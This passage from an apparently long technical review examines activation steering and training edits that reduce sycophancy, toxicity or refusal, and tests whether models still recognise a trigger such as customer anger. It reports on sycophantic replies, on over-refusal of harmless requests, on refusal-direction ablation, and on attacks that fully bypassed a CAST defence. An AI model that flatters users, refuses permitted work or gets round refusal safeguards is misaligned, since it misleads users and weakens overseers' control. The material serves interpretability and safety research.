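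The autonomy vector made the model do much more on its own, so the shared effect isn't entirely inactivity. The vectors also led to different actions. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool vector at a higher strength, 88% were web searches. For the support assistant, the loss of requests for help is the main worry. A vector meant to make it persist with a diagnosis could also stop it from handing the customer over to a human, whether or not it still recognises the customer's anger.

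Yap also compared steering while the model read the prompt with steering while it wrote the reply. At the same strength, the autonomy vector worked when applied only to the prompt but had no significant effect when applied only to the generated tokens. This complicates the advice to protect recognition by steering only the reply. Most of this model's layers are recurrent, so they carry a running summary forward instead of looking back at every earlier token, and the decision to ask or act may already be in that summary when the reply begins.

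An ordinary transformer might behave differently. The writing-only setting also doesn't steer the last token of the prompt, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 already represents much of the reply's emotional tone. The experiment didn't test an edit starting at that token.

### Less flattery, more harshness

The clearest trade-off for the support assistant comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations where it could stand by an earlier answer or give in to the user. Steering the model away from the emotions happy, loving or calm made it less sycophantic but harsher, meaning needlessly critical or negative. Steering towards them made it more sycophantic.

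The loving vector was most active on the flattering or overly supportive parts of sycophantic replies. But its activation also rises before replies to emotional messages in general, so it probably contributes to ordinary sympathy too. If it does, subtracting it would reduce sympathy as well as sycophancy.

The researchers show what happened with a user who believes that their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters.

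| Steering, at a strength of 0.1 | The belief | The fear |
|---|---|---|
| None | Politely explains it as coincidence | Calls the fear real and suggests talking to someone |
| Towards loving | Treats it as "a profound gift" | Suggests painting joyful things instead |
| Away from loving | Rejects it more bluntly | Doesn't mention it |
| Away from calm | Demands proof and declares the user psychotic | Calls the user terrified and demands a psychiatrist at once |

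The last two replies both reject the belief, so a test for sycophancy might score them alike. But steering away from loving removed all mention of the user's fear, while steering away from calm exaggerated the fear. In the first case, the model may have no longer recognized the fear, or it may have recognized it without mentioning it. Asking the steered model how the user feels would help distinguish these possibilities. The unsteered model had already rejected the belief politely, so steering did harm without any benefit in this example, though each result is only a single reply.

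Harshness and sycophancy are partly independent. Steering towards desperate, angry or afraid raised harshness but had mixed effects on sycophancy. In the FIGS prompting experiments, asking the model to be both firm and warm made it give in less, without a large rise in failures to acknowledge the user. The trade-off between them seems to come from the particular vectors used, so a developer who wants a firm but kind assistant needs a direction that reduces flattery without removing warmth.

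### From capability loss to capability budgets

Early experiments with SAE features found that steering could damage a model's general abilities. In 2024, Anthropic tested steering with 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, using two evaluations that covered 11 kinds of bias and two that measured capabilities. Within a limited range of strengths, which the researchers called the sweet spot, steering could change the model's bias without much loss of ability, but some features also affected kinds of bias unrelated to their labels. Other early work used SAE features to strengthen refusal, which also lowered scores on general benchmarks.

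Average scores can hide what an edit has removed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The aggregate scores didn't show this difference.

Researchers now test side effects on many more behaviours, and some decide in advance how much loss they will accept. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest steering that kept the loss within a fixed limit in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, using ordinary difference-of-means vectors. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then measured accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge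 (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense).

If L_k(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, a steering strength α is acceptable when

min_k L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where ε is a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the acceptable strengths, the method picks the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if nothing else qualifies. It then fixes that choice and tests it on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering give 56 cases for each budget.

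| Permitted loss | Cases with any acceptable steering | Of these, effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering changed the average probability of the intended answer by almost the same amount on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Most failures at the strictest budget came from the capability tests, and some of those may be noise. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is √(0.04/1500), or 0.52 points, so the confidence interval extends about one point below the measured change. The edit would therefore fail a one-point budget on that benchmark about half the time.

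The controls make general disturbance an unlikely explanation for the effects on behaviour. Random vectors had average effects close to zero, whether they were matched to the real vector in length or in how much they disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts. Vectors built from the same examples with randomly swapped labels also had average effects close to zero, but individual ones sometimes worked about as well as the real vector, probably because random swapping leaves part of the real direction in place by chance, pointing either the original way or the opposite way.

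Staying within the budget didn't protect abilities outside the three benchmarks. At the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average.

The effects also changed when the models wrote full replies instead of choosing between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, average sycophancy was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Steering against refusal lowered it from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. A developer who chose a vector against hallucination from the multiple-choice results could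 therefore increase hallucination in real conversations.

### Whether anyone tested recognition

General benchmarks can't show that a steered model still recognises an angry customer, because hardly any of their questions depend on anger. Perplexity on ordinary text is nearly as insensitive. Suppose that one token in 500 depends on recognising anger, and that a model that loses this ability assigns each such token 2.7 times less probability. Its average loss, in natural-log units, rises by about 1/500, so its perplexity rises by only 0.2%. An increase that small would go unnoticed within the average rise of 6.6% in Raj's experiments.

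Goyal and Daumé propose checking that an edited model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, that it keeps behaviours related to the one being steered, and that those related behaviours survive a change in the kind of input. They note that researchers seldom test for damage to related behaviours. For the support assistant, related behaviours would include calming the customer and calling a human, which, like the grovelling, depend on recognising the customer's anger.

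*SteeringControl* (2025) comes closer to testing recognition, because it measures how five steering methods affect a range of safety-related behaviours. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and steering against refusal often impaired normative judgement, the model's ability to judge right and wrong. This fits the finding that removing refusal from Llama-3.1-8B also worsened its moral judgement. But a model can recognise harm correctly and still misjudge a moral question, so the loss could come from a step after recognition.

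The table lists what each group of researchers checked after steering, and which of those checks comes closest to a test of recognition.

| Work | Checked after steering | Closest to a test of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 67 behaviours in the replies | Harmful-intent detection, empathy and escalation judgement |
| Raj | Seven behaviours, general benchmarks, mathematics and perplexity | None |
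| Yap | Number and type of tool calls | None |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, on sycophancy | Sycophancy and harshness | Sample replies that mention or omit the user's fear |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Social bias and two capability tests | None |
| *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* | Stereotyped and unrelated outputs | None |
| *SteeringControl* | Several safety-related behaviours | Normative judgement |

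None of these experiments removes a response to a trigger and then tests whether the steered model can say if the trigger is present. The sycophancy experiments would be easy to extend this way. In Raj's multiple-choice questions, the user often states an opinion, and a sycophantic answer agrees with it. After steering against sycophancy, a researcher could ask the model what the user's opinion was.

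A developer could also include recognition in the budget by adding a fourth test to the three benchmarks, such as choosing which of two customers needs a human first. The formula would stay the same, and the method would reject any steering strength that stopped the grovelling but lowered accuracy on that test too much. The test would need many angry messages. With 1,500 of them, the calculation above gives a margin of about one point. With 100 messages and the same 4% of changed answers, the margin would be about four points, too wide to confirm that an edit stays within a three-point budget.

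## Steering methods meant to leave recognition intact

A developer who tests whether the model still recognises the trigger also needs an edit that can pass the test. Researchers have designed several kinds of steering to do less damage than adding or ablating one direction everywhere, mostly to make refusals more selective. Many of these methods protect inputs that don't contain the trigger. In the support example, they would leave polite conversations unchanged. But the developer also needs the model to recognise anger in the angry conversations, where the edit is active.

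### Switching the edit on with a detector

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, which uses a condition vector to detect a kind of prompt and a behaviour vector to change the model's response. They built the condition vector by comparing activations on 4,050 harmful prompts with activations on harmless ones. To build the behaviour vector, they took 100 harmless instructions and contrasted refusing openings such as "Sorry I can't" with compliant ones such as "Sure! Let me". Because both sides of this contrast use the same instructions, the behaviour vector should contain little information about harm.

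While the model runs, CAST computes

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) αv

where v is the behaviour vector, proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along the condition vector c, and sim is cosine similarity. The function f is 1 if the similarity is on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The check and the edit usually happen at different layers. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the check was at layer 7, and a similarity below 0.048 switched on the refusal vector.

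| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0.0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

Lee and colleagues also reversed the sign of v to stop the model from refusing chosen categories of prompt, which is closer to what the support developer wants. They measured only refusal rates, so they didn't test whether the steered model still recognised those categories.

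For the support assistant, the condition vector would come from angry and polite messages about the same faults, and the behaviour vector from grovelling and composed replies to the same messages. When the detector fires, the edit subtracts the behaviour vector to reduce grovelling. If a polite conversation doesn't set off the detector, the model runs without the edit.

The method depends on recognition, so the detector must come before any edit that might weaken the anger signal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, searches only the first 15 layers for the best detection layer and runs the check only while the model reads the prompt. An edit at layer 20 can't affect a check at layer 7 on the same text, because a transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones.

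An edit upstream of the detector can disable it. Suppose polite messages have a similarity of 0.1 to the condition vector, angry ones have 0.3, and the detector fires above 0.2. The developer then also ablates the grovelling direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. If that direction has a cosine of 0.9 with anger, the ablation leaves 19% of the anger signal, by the overlap calculation. The similarity for angry messages falls to about 0.14, so the detector never fires. With a cosine of 0.355, the similarity would fall only to about 0.27, and the detector would still work. If the developer also uses the detector to hand conversations to a human, the ablation would silently stop those handovers.

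A working detector shows that the model registered the anger by layer 7, but it doesn't show whether the layers after the edit can still use that information.

Other researchers have had mixed results with CAST. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) notes that CAST's trigger is all or nothing and stays on for the whole reply. When the detector is strict, it seldom fires, so raising the steering strength does little to reduce toxic text. This limited CAST most in Gemma 2 2B, where steering did not harm capabilities. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST worsened both general knowledge and perplexity. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes two alternatives that don't need a separate detector. One rotates the activation only if it already points partly towards the target, and the other amplifies selected parts of the activation in proportion to their current strength.

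*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that three kinds of attack succeeded 100% of the time against a model defended by CAST. The detector had worked, but when it fired, the steering broke the reply into repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance. The paper concludes that refusal can be readable in one place in the model and controllable in another. Its own method, which steers the output of each block before it joins the residual stream, let through the fewest attacks of the steering defences compared. A developer who counts apologies could make the opposite mistake and treat repetitive text as a success because it contains none.

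### Keeping activations within a normal range

Another way to limit an edit is to change an activation only when it goes outside some range. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used this approach to keep models from drifting out of their usual assistant persona. Their axis is the difference between a model's average activation when it answers as itself and its average when it plays other roles. If v is this axis, their method, activation capping, computes

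h' = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If τ is 10, a reading of 12 stays at 12, while readings of 8 and 2 both become 10. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of readings from a large set of role-playing and ordinary replies. They applied the cap at every token, but only in layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

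One of those benchmarks, EQ-Bench, is closer to a test of recognition than anything in the CAST experiments. It asks models to judge the emotions of characters in dialogues, and the researchers included it because they suspected capping might weaken such skills. But it has only 171 problems, and its characters aren't users talking to the model. A model could do well on it and still misjudge an upset user when the cap is changing its activations most.

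The cap may erase some information about the user's state. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, and emotional disclosures were among the messages that pushed it lowest, so the reading partly reflects how the user is feeling. Once the cap has raised the mildly upset user's 8 and the desperate user's 2 to 10, the reading on this axis no longer distinguishes them. The model may still represent the difference along other directions.

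The example conversations are more encouraging. In one, a simulated user told Llama 3.3 70B about wanting to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model identified the user's suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress and suggested connecting with other people. The capped reply expressed recognition that the original lacked, but this is only one conversation, and the uncapped model may have recognized the distress without saying so.

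The support developer would need a ceiling instead of a floor. Suppose composed replies read up to 4 along the grovelling direction and a grovelling reply reads 9. A ceiling at 4 would lower the grovelling reply's reading by 5 units and leave composed replies unchanged, so the assistant could still apologise once. If the grovelling direction has a cosine of 0.355 with anger, the ceiling would lower the anger reading by 1.8 units, whereas removing all 9 units would lower it by 3.2. Starting the edit at the last token before the reply would also leave the customer's message unedited.

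The normal range may differ between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) built a separate assistant axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Along the English axis, the model's ordinary state was below the English cap in all 30 other languages, and generally further below it in languages with less text on the web. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter normal replies in every other language tested. A support company would have to calibrate its cap and test recognition in each language its customers use.

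### Leaving harmless inputs alone

CAST uses a threshold to decide which inputs to edit. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the threshold with a matrix that produces a different steering vector for each activation:

h' = h + λΔh

They wanted Δh to be almost zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. For the first property, they collected activations from harmless prompts and found the directions in which those activations have almost no component. These directions roughly span the null space of the harmless activations. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this space, so Ph is close to zero for a harmless prompt. They then set Δ = MP and fitted M by regression so that MPh was as close as possible to r on harmful prompts.

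For example, suppose harmless activations always lie along (1, 0), and a harmful prompt gives (1, 1). P turns the first into (0, 0) and the second into (0, 1). M only has to turn (0, 1) into r, since any M leaves (0, 0) unchanged. In a real model, harmless activations have some length in every direction. The method treats the smallest of these lengths as zero, so harmless prompts still receive a little steering.

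AlphaSteer raised the average defence rate against seven attacks from 48.0% to 91.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 20.6% to 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. The average score on four usefulness tests rose from 67.1 to 67.3 in Llama and fell from 77.6 to 75.9 in Qwen. In the same experiments, all three models scored 0% on two mathematics tests when steered with CAST, apparently because its detector classified mathematics problems as harmful. Sheng and colleagues measured refusals and general abilities but did not measure whether the models recognised harm.

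For the support assistant, the null space would come from polite messages, and M would map angry messages to a vector that reduces grovelling. Polite conversations would barely change, but the edit for angry messages would be the same as in ordinary steering, with the same overlap between grovelling and anger.

To protect the anger as well, the developer has to restrict what the edit writes, in addition to which inputs it acts on. If d is the unit vector along which later layers read anger, the developer can replace the grovelling vector r with

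r' = r − (d·r)d

Since d·r' = 0, subtracting any multiple of r' leaves the anger reading at that layer unchanged. The edit is weaker, though, because r' is shorter than r. If the cosine between d and r is 0.355, r' has 93% of r's length, but if the cosine is 0.9, it has only 44%. The guarantee also assumes that the developer has the right d, which a probe may not supply.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

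The most recent comparison of these methods found worse results than some of the original papers reported. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given real help with a harmful request. For each case, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless requests, five that copied the structure of the original and five that reused its dangerous words. The table shows results for two of the four models in the main comparison. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to a harmfulness signal, while plain steering applies the refusal direction to every input.

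| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Harmless not refused | MMLU change | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Harmless not refused | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | | 18.2% | 98.8% | |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 |
| Plain steering | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 |

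CAST made Llama refuse over a quarter more of the nearby harmless requests, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Checking only MMLU would have missed this damage, just as Raj's capability budget missed losses outside its three benchmarks. CAST had failed on mathematics in the AlphaSteer experiments but did not fail on general knowledge here, so its results seem to depend heavily on how researchers tune the detector.

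AlphaSteer also did worse than its original results suggested. Sheng and colleagues found that Llama answered 92.4% of the safe questions in XSTest without steering and 91.2% with it. On the harmless requests in PatchBench, steering reduced the share that Llama answered from 97.1% to 73.8%. Most of this drop came from requests with the same structure as a harmful request, and little came from requests that shared a harmful request's words. The null space protects only inputs that resemble the harmless prompts used to build it.

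These detection errors come from the steering method and don't show that the model itself confuses harmless requests with harmful ones. But they suggest how to test an anger detector. A customer might write "I made a stupid mistake", or report that their boss is furious, and neither message should change how the assistant replies. Another customer might be furious but write politely, and a detector that relies on capital letters would miss the anger.

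### The least disruptive edit

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from a fixed amount of steering and look for the edit that changes everything else least. Their method, COAST, first scales the activation h to length one. It then looks for a new activation x that minimises

J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and r·x = α

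where r is the direction to steer and α is the required reading along it. The matrix Σ sets the cost of changing each direction. The researchers calculate it as the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text, so directions that the model uses more in that text cost more to change. After the edit, the activation gets its original length back.

If J weighted every direction equally, the best edit would be a rotation of h towards or away from r, known as Slerp. COAST starts from the Slerp solution and reduces J by gradient descent while keeping both constraints. The researchers proved that continuous descent from this start leads to the best solution, but in their experiments they took a single step.

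COAST was tested by steering against refusal. At the same rate of successful jailbreaks, it kept up to 20% more accuracy than ordinary vector addition. The gap between COAST and Slerp was much smaller. The table gives averages over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks, Slerp and COAST | Accuracy, Slerp and COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7%, 52.1% | 66.0%, 65.7% |
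| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7%, 54.8% | 60.1%, 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6%, 6.9% | 71.4%, 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3%, 19.5% | 71.9%, 72.2% |

Most of the gain over ordinary addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which Slerp also does, and little from Σ. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the cases where Slerp did better to the size of the step. They also found a correlation below −0.9 between J and accuracy on each of six benchmarks in Qwen. But the points compared came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering would raise J and lower accuracy even if J were a poor measure of damage.

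The experiments measured jailbreaks and performance on six short general benchmarks, but didn't test whether the model still recognised harm. The choice of Σ also creates a risk for recognition, because ordinary web text probably contains few examples of furious customers. Changing the anger direction may therefore incur only a small penalty, and COAST favours changes with small penalties.

Suppose an activation has a reading of 0.6 for grovelling, 0.48 for anger and 0.64 for some common feature, with the three feature directions at right angles. The edit must bring grovelling to zero while keeping the total length at one, so the other readings have to grow. Slerp raises both by a quarter, which takes anger to 0.60. If a change in the common feature is penalized ten times as heavily as a change in anger, the best solution raises anger to 0.75 and the common feature only to 0.66. The assistant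 would stop grovelling but register the customer as much angrier, and might call a human for someone who only needs the disk cleared.

Reversing the penalties fixes this. If changing anger is penalized ten times as heavily, the anger reading rises only from 0.48 to 0.49. Developers can make such a choice by weighting particular features or by calculating Σ from text that matters to them, such as their own support conversations. But Σ can't protect anger that is part of r itself, as it would be if r were built from the company's chat logs. The constraint r·x = α then forces COAST to remove some of the anger along with the grovelling.

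### Removing false refusals

Refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful is the best-studied case of a response that developers want to remove without losing a related one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, worked on examples such as Llama 2 declining to explain how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom. They computed one vector from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it wrongly refused, each compared with ordinary harmless requests. The two vectors overlapped, so they removed the shared part from the second:

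w' = w − λ(v·w)v

Here w is the false-refusal vector, v is the unit vector for true refusal, and λ is 1 for complete separation. They then ablated w' at all layers and tokens. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-chat complied.

| Direction ablated | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look harmful | Safe questions in XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True refusal, v | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
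| False refusal, w | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal, separated, w' | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

Without the separation, ablating the false-refusal vector also made the model comply with almost half of the harmful requests. With it, compliance with harmful requests stayed close to the original level, although the model still refused about a third of the harmless lookalikes. The edit also reduced false refusals in four other models, and accuracy on two general benchmarks changed by at most about one point.

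A developer can choose a compromise by setting λ. If v and w have a cosine of 0.6, ablating w removes 36% of the component along v. With λ = 0.5, the cosine between v and the new vector is 0.35, so ablation removes 12% of that component. With λ = 1, it removes none of it. Wang and colleagues suggest lower values for ambiguous requests, such as how to cut off a fish's head.

SCAN uses a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. In a comparison that takes SCAN's figures from its original paper, it answered 91.8% of the safe XSTest questions, against 85.2% for the separated vector. But it also complied with 6.5% of the unsafe ones, while the separated vector complied with none. SCAN scored 40.5% on MMLU, against 47.2% for the separated vector.

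The separation works less well for adding refusals. When Sheng and colleagues steered with a refusal vector from which they had removed the false-refusal part, the share of safe XSTest questions answered fell from 92.4% to 62.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97.2% to 72.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, although it rose from 82.0% to 87.6% in Gemma-2-9B. Yap's agent experiments suggested that two vectors at right angles can still affect the same behaviour. Training may avoid the problem, since HARC reduced both successful attacks and false refusals, but training changes the model's weights.

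Wang and colleagues didn't ask the edited models which requests were harmful. Their results still give more evidence of recognition than a general benchmark would, because a model that couldn't tell killing a person from killing the lights couldn't refuse to explain the first and still explain the second. The equivalent evidence for the support assistant would be that it stops grovelling to furious customers but still hands over the ones who need a human. To build the edit, the developer would compute one vector for grovelling and another for handing over, then remove from the grovelling vector the part the two share.

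The comparison is limited because in a false refusal the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, so an edit that makes the request look harmless to the model corrects a mistake. The furious customer really is furious, so an edit that made the message look polite would introduce a mistake. Wang and colleagues' measurements can't show whether their edit changes how the model reads the request or only stops the refusal, because either would count as a success for false refusals.

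## Training that separates recognition from response, or ties them together

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it can break the link between recognizing anger and grovelling only indirectly. Training changes the weights, so it could break that link or strengthen it, as HARC does for harm and refusal. The most detailed evidence concerns toxicity, meaning insults, threats and obscenity. The goal there is to stop the model from writing toxic text while keeping its ability to identify such text, which content moderation depends on.

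### Preference training and toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the small model GPT2-medium before and after training it to be less toxic. They focused on the neurons in its feed-forward layers. Each neuron reads the residual stream h along a key vector k and writes along a value vector v, adding

σ(h·k) v

where σ is close to zero when h·k is negative. A neuron therefore links a small act of recognition, the reading along k, to a small response, the writing along v.

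To find the toxic neurons, the researchers trained a probe to 94% accuracy on labelled online comments and picked the 128 value vectors most similar to it. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction at the last layer reduced the score to 0.245.

They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. With up to 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, DPO reduced the score to 0.208 and raised perplexity about as much as the steering had. Small changes across earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the toxic keys, so the neurons with those keys fired less. The toxic keys and values themselves barely changed.

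Multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten brought the score back to 0.458. By the formula above, this can't change whether h·k is positive, so it only makes the neurons fire harder on inputs that already activate them, unless the bias terms that the formula omits matter. Lee and colleagues instead explain that it enlarges the region where the neurons fire. Under either explanation, DPO had left the model able to write toxic text.

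A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a minority of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Setting the activations of 256 toxic neurons in each original model to their values after DPO reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, depending on the model.

These experiments measure what the models write and which neurons fire, so they don't show whether DPO preserved recognition. As with steering by addition, toxic and polite text could stay distinct in the residual stream while some neurons stop responding to the difference.

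### Filtering out toxic text, or adding it

A developer could also try to prevent the response by removing toxic text from the pretraining data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored documents for toxicity from 0 to 1 and trained models on data filtered at different thresholds. To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model to classify toxic text and tested it on four sets of examples. They separately measured toxicity in the text the models wrote. The table shows results for C4, a large collection of web pages, relative to the model trained on all of it.

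| Documents removed | Text kept | Identifying toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering weakened identification, but it reduced toxic writing about ten times as much. The smaller losses in identification may be noise, because the paper's two sets of scores for models trained on all of C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The loss under the strictest filter is clearer. Most of it came from two sets of adversarially written hate speech, where accuracy fell from 89.0% to 82.1% on one and from 84.2% to 75.6% on the other.

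Having less training data doesn't explain this. When Longpre and colleagues filtered for text quality instead, they kept only 45.6% of the data, yet identification improved by 1.8%. The models could also have relearned the skill during fine-tuning, but the strictly filtered one still did worse. A support company that removed every angry conversation from its training data might end up with an assistant that misses subtle anger.

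Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried adding toxic text instead. They reasoned that a model that rarely sees a concept may represent it along a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering along that direction does more damage. They defined the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i·v_j| over all j ≠ i

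The researchers first trained tiny transformers with a four-dimensional residual stream on 12 kinds of sequence. Twelve directions can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, and the largest overlap between any two must be at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or 0.43. When some sequences were rare in the training data, their directions were more entangled than the others. The entanglement fell towards the average as they added examples.

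They then trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. To steer the models away from toxicity, they shifted the outputs of 30 attention heads. The table shows average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. It also shows the models' prediction loss on ordinary web text.

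| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

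On ToxiGen, weak steering made the model trained on toxic text less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and it damaged the model's predictions much less. On Real Toxicity Prompts, this advantage nearly disappeared at higher strengths. The model trained on toxic text scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen texts, which may have favoured steering on that test.

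The evidence that toxicity became less entangled in Olmo is weaker. Li and colleagues infer it from probes on the attention heads, which were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the clean one. But higher probe accuracy doesn't show that the direction overlaps less with others. Strong steering also raised the loss by 0.61 in the model trained with 10% toxic text and by 0.28 in the clean one. If toxicity were less entangled in the model trained with toxic text, its loss should have risen less, although the steering may not have been equally strong in the two models.

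The toxic text helped with DPO as well as steering. After DPO, the model with 10% toxic text scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on Real Toxicity Prompts, compared with 38.9 and 29.7 for the clean model. The toxic text helped ordinary fine-tuning much less. Above 10%, more toxic text made the steered models more toxic again.

The models also became better at recognizing toxic text as its share of the training data grew, but Li and colleagues measured this before steering. Their results show that the same pretraining can improve recognition and make the response easier to remove, but not that recognition survives the removal. Repeating the identification test on the steered models would check this.

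### Supplying the response during training

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an unwanted response. If the support company trains its assistant on old chat logs, the assistant may learn the agents' grovelling along with the company's procedures. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. They proposed either subtracting a trait's vector whenever the trained model runs, or adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

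Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to learn the trait. If the logs show grovelling at a strength of 5 and the vector supplies 4, the weights need to supply only 1, and only that 1 remains once the developer removes the vector. The deployed model runs without any edit, so nothing interferes with its activations while it reads an angry message.

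Preventative steering usually reduces capability less than steering after training. When the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training, strongly enough to undo the increase, cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and preserved MMLU scores.

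Preserving MMLU scores doesn't rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that made them strongly sycophantic or prone to hallucinate, with trait scores of 89% to 100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering at various strengths. The table shows results at the highest strength, and its last column shows how often harmful requests succeeded against models trained on the hallucination data.

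| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests answered, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0%, 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3%, 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2%, 6.3% |

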